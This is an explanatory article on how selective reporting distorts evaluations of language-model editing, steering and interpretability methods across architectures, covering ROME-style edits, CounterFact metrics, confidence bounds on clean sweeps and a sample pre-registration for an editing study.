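# Selective reporting and negative results in evaluations of model-editing and interpretability methods

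## Model editing, interpretability methods and selective reporting

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold everything it has learned. Model editing changes some of those weights so that the model answers chosen questions differently but otherwise behaves the same. Interpretability methods are meant to show what the weights represent or do, or what the activations do. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text.

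Researchers usually develop a model-editing or interpretability method on one or two models and then try it on others, where it may work, fail or not run at all. Selective reporting means choosing what to include in the paper based on those outcomes. It makes the method look better and more general than it is, and readers can't reliably compare it with a rival method whose failures were reported.

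### How a locate-then-edit method changes one fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and for each token it passes a vector, called the hidden state, up through the stack. Each layer adds the outputs of two blocks to that vector. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block (often called an MLP) processes each token separately. The feed-forward block consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them.

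*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In its running example, the model GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the edit is meant to change the completion to "Paris".

Meng and colleagues search for the right layer with a method they call causal tracing, which takes three runs of the model. They first run the prompt normally and save all the hidden states. They then run it with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model answer incorrectly. In the last run they keep the noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one layer and one token, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average,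 and restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came through the feed-forward blocks, so they edit the second matrix of one such block, at layer 18. Individual subjects can differ from these averages, as with "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name.

ROME treats this second matrix as a lookup table. The vector that enters it is a key, the vector that comes out is a value. To get the key for the Space Needle, the researchers feed the model several short texts that end in the name and average the vector that enters the matrix at the last token. To get the new value, they search by gradient descent for an output vector that would make the model continue with "Paris", with a penalty if the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" drift from what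 they were. Up to here no weight has changed. The edit itself is one formula:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

$W$ is the old matrix, $\hat{W}$ is the new one, $k_*$ is the key for the subject and $v_*$ is the new value. The old matrix's output for that key is $Wk_*$, so $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap the edit must close, and $\Lambda$ is that gap divided by a single number. $C$ is the uncentred covariance of keys in ordinary text (the average of $kk^{\top}$), and $C^{-1}$ is its inverse. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia. The superscript $\top$ means that a column vector is turned into a row, so the product of $\Lambda$ and the row is a matrix. All rows of that matrix are multiples of one vector, which is why it is called "rank one".

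The edit is designed so that multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Any other key $k$ gets its old value plus $\Lambda$ times the number $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k$. Including $C$ keeps the sum of squares of these unwanted shifts as small as possible over ordinary text, but it does not eliminate them, and they add up over many edits.

One successor, MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), writes thousands of facts at once by solving one least-squares problem for the whole batch and spreading the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters). Another, AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), projects the change onto the null space of the keys whose answers should stay the same, so multiplying the change by any of those keys gives zero. In practice the result is only approximately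 zero, because Fang and colleagues count every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero, and it holds only for the directions present in their sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT to represent locate-then-edit methods.

### Efficacy, generalization and specificity

The usual test for such edits is CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records released with ROME. Each record contains a false fact to insert, one prompt for the edit, two paraphrases of that prompt, and ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects for which the old answer is true and the model should still give it. For the Space Needle, the neighbourhood prompts would be about other places in Seattle.

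Write $o^*$ for the new answer ("Paris") and $o^c$ for the old one ("Seattle"). Meng and colleagues define the three scores as follows:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$ on the edit prompt.
- Generalization is the same share on the paraphrases.
- Specificity is the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the inequality runs the other way, $P(o^c) > P(o^*)$.

Recent work keeps these definitions; *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) has them almost unchanged.

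An edit counts as a full success on efficacy if the model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle", even if the probabilities are only 0.002 and 0.001 and the model would answer something else. As a result, wrecking a model raises its efficacy score. A model whose probabilities no longer have anything to do with the question will rank the new answer above the old one about half the time, so it scores about 50% on efficacy, and also on the other two metrics. An unedited model scores much lower on efficacy (22.2% for GPT-2 XL and about 15% for GPT-J) because CounterFact uses new answers that are improbable to begin with.

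In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT-J with four methods. Two of these were fine-tuning, which here means ordinary further training on the new facts, and MEND, which trains an auxiliary network to propose weight changes.

| Method, 10,000 edits on GPT-J | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Harmonic mean | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
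| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 | 293.9 | 15.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 | 618.4 | 31.1 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 619.9 | 40.1 |

Fluency measures word variety and drops when the model repeats itself, while consistency compares generated text with reference articles from Wikipedia. ROME's three scores are all within half a point of 50, and its consistency has fallen from 29.4 to 3.3. A model whose output carried no useful information would score about the same. Yet the harmonic mean of the three scores, the usual summary figure, is more than twice that of the unedited model.

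An older dataset, zsRE, is better at exposing such a collapse because its efficacy metric requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction, so guessing scores close to zero. Fang and colleagues report that after 2,000 sequential edits, GPT-J edited with MEND scored 46.2% on CounterFact efficacy and 0.7% on zsRE efficacy. A reader who saw only the first number might think MEND was a weak editor that worked on nearly half of its facts. CounterFact is better for measuring specificity. zsRE tests specificity with a randomly chosen unrelated fact, and Meng and colleagues found in the ROME paper that this test hardly registers damage to neighbouring subjects.

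### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Editing has agreed scores, whatever their faults. Interpretability methods have fewer, and what counts as success depends on the claim.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers asked which linguistic properties they could extract from a layer. A probe succeeds if it classifies new texts correctly and clearly outperforms the same classifier trained on a network with random weights. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Meng and colleagues give this limitation as a reason to intervene on the model instead.

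A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature has a readable meaning, such as "text about bridges". By mid-2024, according to a survey by Barez and colleagues, researchers could extract features this way from models with billions of parameters. To succeed, an SAE must produce sums close enough to the original activations that the model behaves much the same when it runs on the rewritten version. The features should also mean what their labels claim. If someone proposes the SAE as a tool, it should beat simpler tools at the same job, which meeting the first two criteria does not guarantee. The survey lists known problems with SAEs, including dead features, which never switch on, and features that change when training starts from a different random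 seed.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In a common version, the researcher subtracts the average activation on rude texts from the average on polite ones, then adds a multiple of the difference to the hidden state at one layer. Steering works if the output becomes more polite as the multiple grows, while the text stays fluent and the model's other abilities remain intact. These conditions resemble efficacy and specificity, and a large enough multiple can achieve efficacy without specificity.

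### What differs between architecture families

All these methods work on the model's internals, so they depend on how its parts are arranged. Architecture families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi share the general transformer design but differ in internal details.

Names are the most trivial difference between model families. The matrix that ROME edits is called `c_proj` in the standard code for GPT-2, `fc_out` in GPT-J and `down_proj` in Llama. A script that looks for the wrong name stops with an error, so the failure is visible. Some families also store several matrices as one. Phi-3 combines the query, key and value projections of its attention block into a single matrix, and two of the projections in its feed-forward block into another, while Llama keeps them all separate. Code written for separate matrices must then split the combined ones in the right places.

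Normalisation can make a model edit go wrong without triggering an error message. GPT-2 and Llama add the output of the feed-forward block directly into the next hidden state, so a change in the output carries over at full size. Gemma-2 first rescales the output to a standard size, so doubling the output barely changes the hidden state. An editing formula that assumes plain addition therefore gives the wrong result for Gemma-2.

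Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ as well. Some put an invisible start token before every string, even when a script tokenizes only the word "Paris". If the script then takes the first token as the answer, it looks up the probability of the start token instead of "Paris". K S and Hariharan (2026) ran into this misalignment on Gemma-2 in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They found AlphaEdit effective on Qwen2.5 and small Llama models but not on Phi-3 or Gemma-2.

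When a model differs more from the standard design, researchers have to decide what counts as applying the method to it. Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, has no separate feed-forward block, so *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) tried ROME on three different matrices instead. Masked diffusion models fill in blanks instead of continuing a text, so *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) appends blanks to the prompt and scores the new answer in those positions.

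Ordinary benchmarks mostly avoid this trouble. They give the model a question and score the text it returns, while the model's own code handles fused matrices and normalisation. Benchmarks that compare the probabilities of answers can still go wrong over a start token. Adding a model to a benchmark often means changing one line, whereas adding one to an editing study can require a new search for the layer to edit and new covariance statistics. An SAE or a probe has to be trained afresh for each model, because the activations of two models have no common coordinates. This extra work partly explains why so many combinations of method and model go untested. It also gives a researcher whose first attempt on a new model fails a respectable reason to drop the model without reporting the failure.

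### Four ways in for selective reporting

If method A works on four of eight models and its paper reports only those four, its published success rate is 100%. If method B works on six of the same eight and its paper reports all eight, its published rate is 75%, even though B is the better method. Results can shape a report through four choices: the models, the metrics, the settings, and when to stop testing.

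Testing only a few models is not selective reporting in itself. Fang and colleagues reported AlphaEdit on three models, and there is no sign that they tried others and left them out. Reporting becomes selective when the results determine which models are included, but a reader cannot tell from the finished table whether this happened. The same applies to the methods that a study compares. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of edits to moral judgements, leaves out MEND, and a footnote explains that the method showed unexpected performance problems, probably because of an error in the software library. The footnote deserves credit for disclosing the omission. But the bug was suspected because the results were bad, and good results from a faulty library would probably not have been checked in the same way.

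The table above shows how reporting only selected metrics can mislead. Fine-tuning scores higher than MEMIT on efficacy, 99.4 to 98.9, but its damage shows up in specificity and more plainly in fluency, where it scores less than half as high as the unedited model. Reporting only efficacy would favor the wrong method, even though the numbers were accurate.

Settings include the layer, the strength of the edit, the wording of prompts, the random seed and the dataset. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues show that the success of an edit depends heavily on the layer and token they target. So a researcher who tries every layer and reports the best result, while running the rival method on its defaults, creates part of the advantage through tuning. Their own comparison is uneven in this respect, as they disclose. They searched for good fine-tuning settings on a sample of 50 records, but ran another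 baseline, Knowledge Neurons, on the defaults of someone else's reimplementation.

The stopping point matters most for sequential editing, in which researchers make one edit after another on the same model. Meng and colleagues found that ROME did well on GPT-J up to 10 edits but was already degrading at 32, while MEND did well with one edit but declined rapidly by the sixth. A study that tested only one edit would find both methods sound. Researchers also bias a result upwards if they stop debugging or repeating runs as soon as it looks right.

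Selective reporting differs from fraud, which is inventing or altering data. Every figure in a selective report may be accurate, and every omission may have had a reason that seemed good at the time, such as a page limit or a suspected bug. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, attribute such choices to researchers' beliefs and preferences and to the norms and incentives of their discipline, and note that negative results are less likely to be published. Hiding a failure to mislead readers is closer to misconduct, but an omission misinforms them equally whatever the motive. Remedies aimed at dishonest researchers will miss most selective reporting.

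### Not running, doing nothing and doing damage

Researchers use the word "failure" for at least three different events. One is a software failure, in which a method does not run on a model because the code stops with an error or does not support the architecture. For example, the official code of Knowledge Editor, an early editing method, did not edit GPT-2, so Meng and colleagues used another group's reimplementation.

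A method can also run to the end and have no effect. MEND after 10,000 edits is the clearest case in the table, with an efficacy of 15.7 against 15.2 for the unedited model. It also has the best specificity of the four methods, because it left the model almost unchanged. ROME damaged the model in the same experiment. The difference matters to a user, because an edit without effect only wastes some computing time, while a damaging edit ruins the model. But efficacy ranks ROME above MEND, at 50.2 against 15.7, and the only protection against being misled is to print the unedited model's scores next to theirs. Fluency would not have been enough to reveal the damage, since ROME lost only about 5% of it.

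A blank cell in a table of results can mean any of these, or that nobody ran the test. For example, Meng and colleagues left the editing method SERAC out of the MEMIT comparison because its code was not yet public.

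## Choosing the models on which a method will be tested

Researchers also choose most models for practical reasons, like the one that kept SERAC out of the MEMIT comparison. They consider which models the released code supports, which fit on their hardware, and which earlier papers used.

### Code, hardware and precedent

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library for finding circuits, the small sets of components that produce one behaviour of a model. The library can search for circuits in any model that TransformerLens, a common package for reading and changing activations, can load, which includes more than two hundred architectures. Changing a model's weights is harder, because someone must first write an entry that maps the library's component names to the weight matrices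 of that model family. Seth and colleagues used only their Llama, Qwen and Gemma entries in their own experiments. They have tried six of their thirteen search algorithms on several families, but have validated the other seven only on GPT-2, with a single task. Anyone who wants a quick result from one of those seven will probably start with GPT-2 as well.

GPU memory also limits which models researchers can test. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers and recorded how the largest open model in each scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40%, although much better open models were available. A model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. Small models have improved a great deal since that survey,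 so the percentage is out of date, but memory is still a constraint.

Researchers also choose models out of habit. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on what transformers know about syntax. BERT alone supplied 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together supplied 58%. They attribute this mostly to BERT being available early, performing well and suiting many questions. Following precedent can be reasonable. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses GPT-2 as its main model because earlier studies of the same question did, which makes the results comparable, and adds Llama 2 and Phi-2 as a check.

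A sample chosen for these reasons can favour success, even though none of them concerns results. Developers adjust a new method until it works on the model they are using, so its default settings suit that model. Other people then port the code to new models, and usually publish only the ports that work. Over time, the list of supported models becomes partly a list of models on which the method succeeded, and a newcomer who tests "all supported models" may not know that the sample is biased. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because abandoned ports go unrecorded.

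### What a clean sweep of three or eight models is worth

Suppose a method passes on every model in a study, by whatever criterion of success the study uses. Let $p$ be the share of all relevant models on which it would pass. If the researchers drew $n$ models independently and at random, the chance that all of them pass is $p^n$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ that brings this chance down to 5%:

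$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

With any pass rate below the bound, a clean sweep would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Models tested, all passed | Lower bound on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 59 | 95% |

Three passes out of three are compatible with a method that fails on most models. With seven passes out of eight, the lower confidence bound on the method's success rate is 53%. If the researchers drop the failed model without saying so and report seven out of seven, a reader will calculate a bound of 65%.

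The number $n$ counts models, and counting combinations of model and benchmark instead inflates it. *ALOE* (2026) introduces an editing method and reports "no failure cell" in nine such combinations. These involve only three models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Qwen3 model), so the bound is 37%, not the 72% that nine independent models would have given. The claim also depends on what counts as failure. ALOE's efficacy and specificity are high throughout, but its generalization to paraphrases lies between 0.217 and 0.472, below the best rival results on each model. The same experiments show that results on one model family can be a poor guide to results on another. AlphaEdit was competitive on Llama-2. On Llama-3.1 its generalization stayed high, but its specificity fell to 0.33–0.58. On Qwen3 it scored well below ALOE in both efficacy and specificity. These AlphaEdit results come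 from a paper introducing a competing method, but K S and Hariharan, who had no rival method to promote, also found AlphaEdit's success uneven.

A model on which the developers tuned the method shouldn't count towards $n$, the number of models tested, because there would have been no paper if the method had failed on that model.

The formula also assumes random sampling, but nobody samples models at random. It isn't clear whether the population would be all models in use today, all transformers, or every model somebody might train next year. If the method is more likely to work on the chosen models than on others, the real pass rate can be well below the bound, and no correction to the formula will fix that.

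The assumption of independence also fails, because developers derive new models from older ones and train on text that older ones wrote, as *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out. These relationships are strong enough that *PhyloLM* (2024), using a technique from population genetics, recovers known families of models from the tokens they generate. In the extreme case, where members of a family always pass or fail together, eight models from two families count as two draws, and the bound drops from 69% to 22%. For milder dependence, survey statisticians divide $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of models per family and $\rho$ is the correlation of their results. With two families of four and a correlation of 0.5, eight models count as about 3.2, and the bound is roughly 39%. Nobody knows the right $\rho$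 for editing methods, so these figures are only illustrative.

All of this concerns general claims. A paper that claims only that the method works on at least one model needs results from just one.

### Three steering methods on up to 36 models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on many more models than the handful covered in each method's original paper.

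DoLa is meant to make a model's answers more factual. It uses the logit lens, which multiplies the hidden state of an intermediate layer by the matrix that normally turns the last hidden state into next-token scores. This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. DoLa finds the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one and scores each plausible token by $\log(q_L/q_P)$, where $q_L$ is the token's final probability and $q_P$ is its probability at the earlier layer. This favors tokens that gain probability between the two layers, on the theory that factual knowledge enters late.

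The original paper reported results for DoLa only on Llama 1. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models in seven families (they count each generation of Llama as a family) and searched for good settings on each. On the TruthfulQA measure that scores only the model's top answer, Llama 1 7B rose from 0.26 to 0.32 and Pythia 6.9B from 0.23 to 0.26. Of the other eight models, five stayed the same and three got worse. Qwen 2 72B fell the most, from 0.44 to 0.39. On FACTOR, another test of factual accuracy, Llama 1 gained five points, Pythia lost three, and no other model moved by more than one. So the only model with a clear gain on both tests came from the family in the original paper. The original paper also reported too large a gain for Llama 1, because its code skipped a normalisation step. On a second TruthfulQA measure, it gave a score of 0.64, but the correct figure is 0.52 (the model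 scores 0.41 without DoLa).

DoLa also shows that a shared family name is a poor guide to whether two models are independent tests of a method. Llama 1 and Llama 2 share a developer and most of their design, but DoLa works on only one of them.

The other two methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt. Normally, a researcher might show the model five pairs such as "hot, cold" and then ask for the opposite of "tall". To make a function vector, the researcher averages the output of each of a few influential attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) over such prompts, then sums the averages. The researcher adds this vector to the hidden state when the model sees "tall" with no examples. The task vector method is simpler, because the researcher just copies the hidden state at one layer from a prompt with examples and overwrites the hidden state of the prompt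 without them.

Da Silva and colleagues tested steering on 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and 11 tasks including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. They compared each model's accuracy under steering with its accuracy when shown five examples. The table gives the share of model–task pairs in which steering recovered at least the stated fraction of the five-example accuracy.

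| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, tuned | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Tuned function vectors did best, but even they failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of the pairs. The paper gives no count of whole models on which the vectors failed. The comparison also favours function vectors, because they were tuned more. Da Silva and colleagues searched over the layer for both methods, but for function vectors they also searched over eight numbers of heads and eight strengths. Each time, they kept the best result on only 50 test words per task. With default settings, function vectors do worse than task vectors at every threshold. Task vectors also worked decently on all seven of the models with 13 billion parameters or more,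 so someone who can't run a large search may well do better with them.

The default settings were based on narrow evidence. In the original study, performance on GPT-J levelled off after about 10 heads. On a capitals task, Mistral 7B showed no effect until the vector combined 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of its heads. A researcher who ran Mistral with the published settings would have concluded that function vectors don't work in that model.

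Da Silva and colleagues also looked for an architectural explanation by comparing numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, activation functions, context lengths and other features. They found no pattern, although Gemma 2 9B behaved unlike all the other models. They lacked the resources for controlled experiments, so architecture may still have effects that a comparison of 36 models can't separate from those of different training data. All 36 were also transformers that generate text from left to right.

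### In what respects a finding can carry over

"Works on another model" can mean several things, especially for interpretability methods. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five respects in which a finding about one model may hold for another:

- Functional: the other model has a component that does the same job, wherever it sits.
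- Developmental: the component appears at a similar point in training.
- Positional: it sits in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relational: it interacts with other components in the same way, for instance by using the output of a particular kind of attention head.
- Configurational: it occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott regards functional agreement as the minimum for calling two components the same, and the rest as additional evidence.

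Trott's experiment covers the developmental and positional respects. It measures "1-back" heads, which are attention heads that attend mostly to the previous token. Trott tested four sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds per size. He ran each model, as it stood at 16 points during training, on ten English stories. For each head, he averaged the share of attention that went to the previous token.

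In nearly every run, strong 1-back attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves of two runs had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more steeply, with a higher peak. The heads' position was less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model they ended up in layer 3 under some seeds and layer 4 under others, and across sizes they tended only loosely towards the middle layers.

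As Trott says, this is close to the easiest case one could choose, because the models come from one family, were trained on the same data, and were compared on a very simple kind of head. He also measured only where the heads attend, not what the model uses them for. Still, if the layer shifts between two runs that differ only in their random seed, it's risky to reuse ROME's layer 18 from GPT-2 XL in a new model, or to pick the layer at the same relative depth. Researchers should search for the layer again and report that they did.

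If a test is easy enough to run on every model a user cares about, choosing test models is no longer a sampling problem. This gives some force to the objection that nobody needs to generalise across models because automated tools can now find a circuit afresh in each new one. Trott replies that a field with thousands of such results would still need some account of which models resemble each other, and how.

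*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models' activations on a similarity index from 0 to 1. The models scored 0.875 with one another in the layers before the model settles on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. This suggests that findings about how models read their input should carry over to other models better than findings about late-layer reasoning, but somebody would have to confirm this by repeating findings on other models. The study has more direct evidence on attention heads. Older models mostly use multi-head attention, where every head has its own keys and values, while many newer ones use grouped-query attention, where several heads share them. Intervening on the most influential single head flipped up to 43–63% of answers in the multi-head models but 20% in the grouped-query ones. A method that looks for one decisive head may therefore succeed on GPT-2 and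 find little on a current model.

### Trials beyond the familiar families

A few studies have tested a method on models that differ more radically. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* found that ROME could insert facts through any of the three matrices tested, over a range of early to middle layers. But methods that block attention between chosen tokens have no direct equivalent in Mamba, which has no attention, so the researchers had to adapt them.

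*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* probably has the best design so far, because it compares each unusual model with a close conventional relative. This makes a failure much easier to trace than it would be on a model chosen at random. One pair is Dream, which fills in blanks, and Qwen2.5, the left-to-right model whose weights Dream started from. In both kinds of model, the best place to edit was the feed-forward blocks in early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject, and edits with one-token answers succeeded. With longer answers, performance fell much more sharply in the diffusion models. The researchers had optimised the edit only for an entirely blank answer, but the model fills in a long answer bit by bit, passing through partly filled states. Including those states in the optimisation restored most of the performance.

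Studies that test steering methods on varied models often find that a method's effect is weaker or less clean on some of them. *Steering at the Source* (2026) identifies attention heads that control the style of a model's text. Such heads also exist in Gemma 3 12B and in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks), but in these models they are spread over several layers. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), trained steering tokens achieved unseen pairs of behaviours 76.9% of the time on Qwen3-8B but only 39.5% on Llama3-8B. The paper's baseline of plain written instructions scored about the same on Llama, at 40.2%, which suggests that the low score there reflects the model more than the steering tokens.

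Other claims of generality go further than the tests behind them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) repeats its logit-lens analysis on two non-transformers, Mamba and RWKV, but leaves testing steering on them to future work. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) trains an SAE on Mamba, compares its features with those of an existing SAE for Pythia, and concludes from their near-complete match that transformer methods are likely to transfer. The Pythia SAE has 32,768 features and the Mamba SAE has 12,288, which gives each Mamba feature more chances of a match. The paper discloses this, but it does not test on Mamba the methods it expects to transfer.

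Averages can hide failures even when the sample is broad. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) covers seven Mamba-type models and reports an average improvement of 8.27%. It also reports an average of 23.0% after excluding cases where the model was already near its ceiling or did not improve. Excluding the cases without improvement guarantees a higher average, so 8.27% is the better figure to quote.

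### Picking models that break an assumption

Since a random sample is out of reach, the better course is to look for models on which the method ought to fail. Researchers can start by writing down everything the method takes for granted about the architecture. The formulas give some of this, but the code often gives more, such as a hard-coded matrix name or a fixed position for the subject token. For each assumption they then pick at least one model that violates it. For a locate-then-edit method the list might look like this:

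| Assumption | Model that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The code finds each feed-forward matrix separately, under a known name | Phi-3 |
| The feed-forward output enters the hidden state at full size | Gemma-2 |
| Every token passes through the same feed-forward block | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Each answer token depends only on the tokens before it | LLaDA or Dream |
| The layer has a feed-forward block | Mamba |

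A method that targets single attention heads would need to be tested on a grouped-query model, and one that reads the first token of an answer on a model whose tokenizer inserts a start token. K S and Hariharan chose Phi-3 and Gemma-2 partly because both depart from the Llama design, and AlphaEdit failed on both.

Where possible, each of these models should be paired with one that is similar in size and training but satisfies the assumption, as Dream can be with Qwen2.5. Gemma-2 is a less convenient choice because it differs from Llama in normalisation, activation function and tokenizer, so a failure on it wouldn't show which difference was responsible. The list should also include a couple of models that satisfy all the method's assumptions, preferably from different developers and generations. Testing only unusual architectures would have missed DoLa's failure on Llama 2, and the causes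 may lie in training data that developers don't publish.

The lower-bound formula does not apply to a sample like this, since the researchers picked the models to be hard. Passing on five of seven such models may be more impressive than passing on three of three familiar ones, and researchers should explain how they chose the models so that readers don't mistake five-sevenths for a typical success rate. A failure is also informative, since it shows a limit of the method's scope, provided the researchers fixed the list before they saw any results.

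If there is only enough money to test one extra model, it should violate whichever of the method's assumptions most of the intended users' models violate. At present, this is a reason to choose a mixture-of-experts or grouped-query model over Mamba.

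## Registering the scope and the criteria of success in advance

A list of difficult models is convincing only if the researchers could not change it once they had seen the results. Researchers usually show this through pre-registration. Before collecting results, they write down their hypotheses, models, measures and decision rules, and deposit the dated plan where they can't alter it unnoticed.

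### How repeated testing produces a success

Suppose a method does nothing useful, and a study tests it by a rule that a useless method passes by luck 5% of the time. The chance that the method fails $k$ independent tests in a row is $0.95^k$, so the chance of at least one apparent success is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - 0.95^k$$

If a method has no effect and each independent test has a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 34% for 8 tests and 64% for 20. If a paper reports all eight tests, readers see one success and seven failures and can draw the right conclusion, but if it reports only the success, the result looks like a single test with a 5% error rate.

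The tests can be different models, or different layers, edit strengths or prompt wordings tried on the same model, and the number of tests multiplies when these are combined. A researcher who tries 20 settings on each of eight models and keeps the best one each time should expect a useless method to pass on about five of the eight (8 × 0.64). Neighbouring layers and related models tend to give similar results, so the true figures will usually be lower than the formula gives, but readers can't correct for tests that the paper doesn't mention.

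It also matters when researchers state a method's scope. Suppose an editing method works on Llama and Qwen but fails on Gemma-2 and Phi-3. The researchers can then write that it is meant for models with Llama-style layers, which will fit every result they have because they chose the scope to match the results. If they had written this before running the experiments, it would have been a prediction that could fail.

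Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, showed how much results can vary with a researcher's design choices. The experiment tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number. Vaccaro combined nine models with three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gives 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all show human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check. Each version used a single question, so part of the spread is ordinary variation between questions. The experiment does not establish how often researchers select results in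 this way.

### Contents of a registration

A registration for an editing study should fix at least the exact checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), the rule for excluding a model, the tuning budget for each model, the success threshold relative to the unedited model, the maximum number of edits, the summary statistic, and how the paper will report deviations from the plan. Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents adds a history of pilot runs and a distinction between confirmatory work, which tests a stated hypothesis, and exploratory work, which looks for new ones. The short example below is for a hypothetical editing method, X, which its developers built on GPT-J.

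| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | X can insert 1,000 facts, one after another, into left-to-right transformers with 3 to 31 billion parameters. |
| Models | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3-mini, each with the hash of its weight files and its numerical precision. |
| Pilots so far | About 300 runs on GPT-J. Two runs of 100 edits on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both successful. None on the other seven. |
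| Exclusion | Only if the unedited model prefers the true answer on fewer than 70% of the CounterFact prompts, checked before any edit. If X does not run after three working days of porting, the model stays in the count as a failure. |
| Tuning | 20 configurations per model for X, and 20 each for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on 100 records outside the test set. The highest harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity decides. |
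| Edits | 1,000 CounterFact records in three random orders, with scores after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 edits. No run stops early because of its scores. |
| Success on a model | After 1,000 edits, averaged over the three orders and compared with the unedited model: efficacy up by at least 60 points, generalization up by at least 40, specificity down by at most 10, fluency down by at most 5%. |
| Summary | The number of successes out of eight, plus every score for every model. The phrase "works across model families" requires at least six successes. |
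| Deviations | A table giving each change, its date, the reason, and whether anyone had seen results by then. Results under the original rule appear beside the new ones wherever they exist. |
| Other analyses | Labelled as exploratory. |

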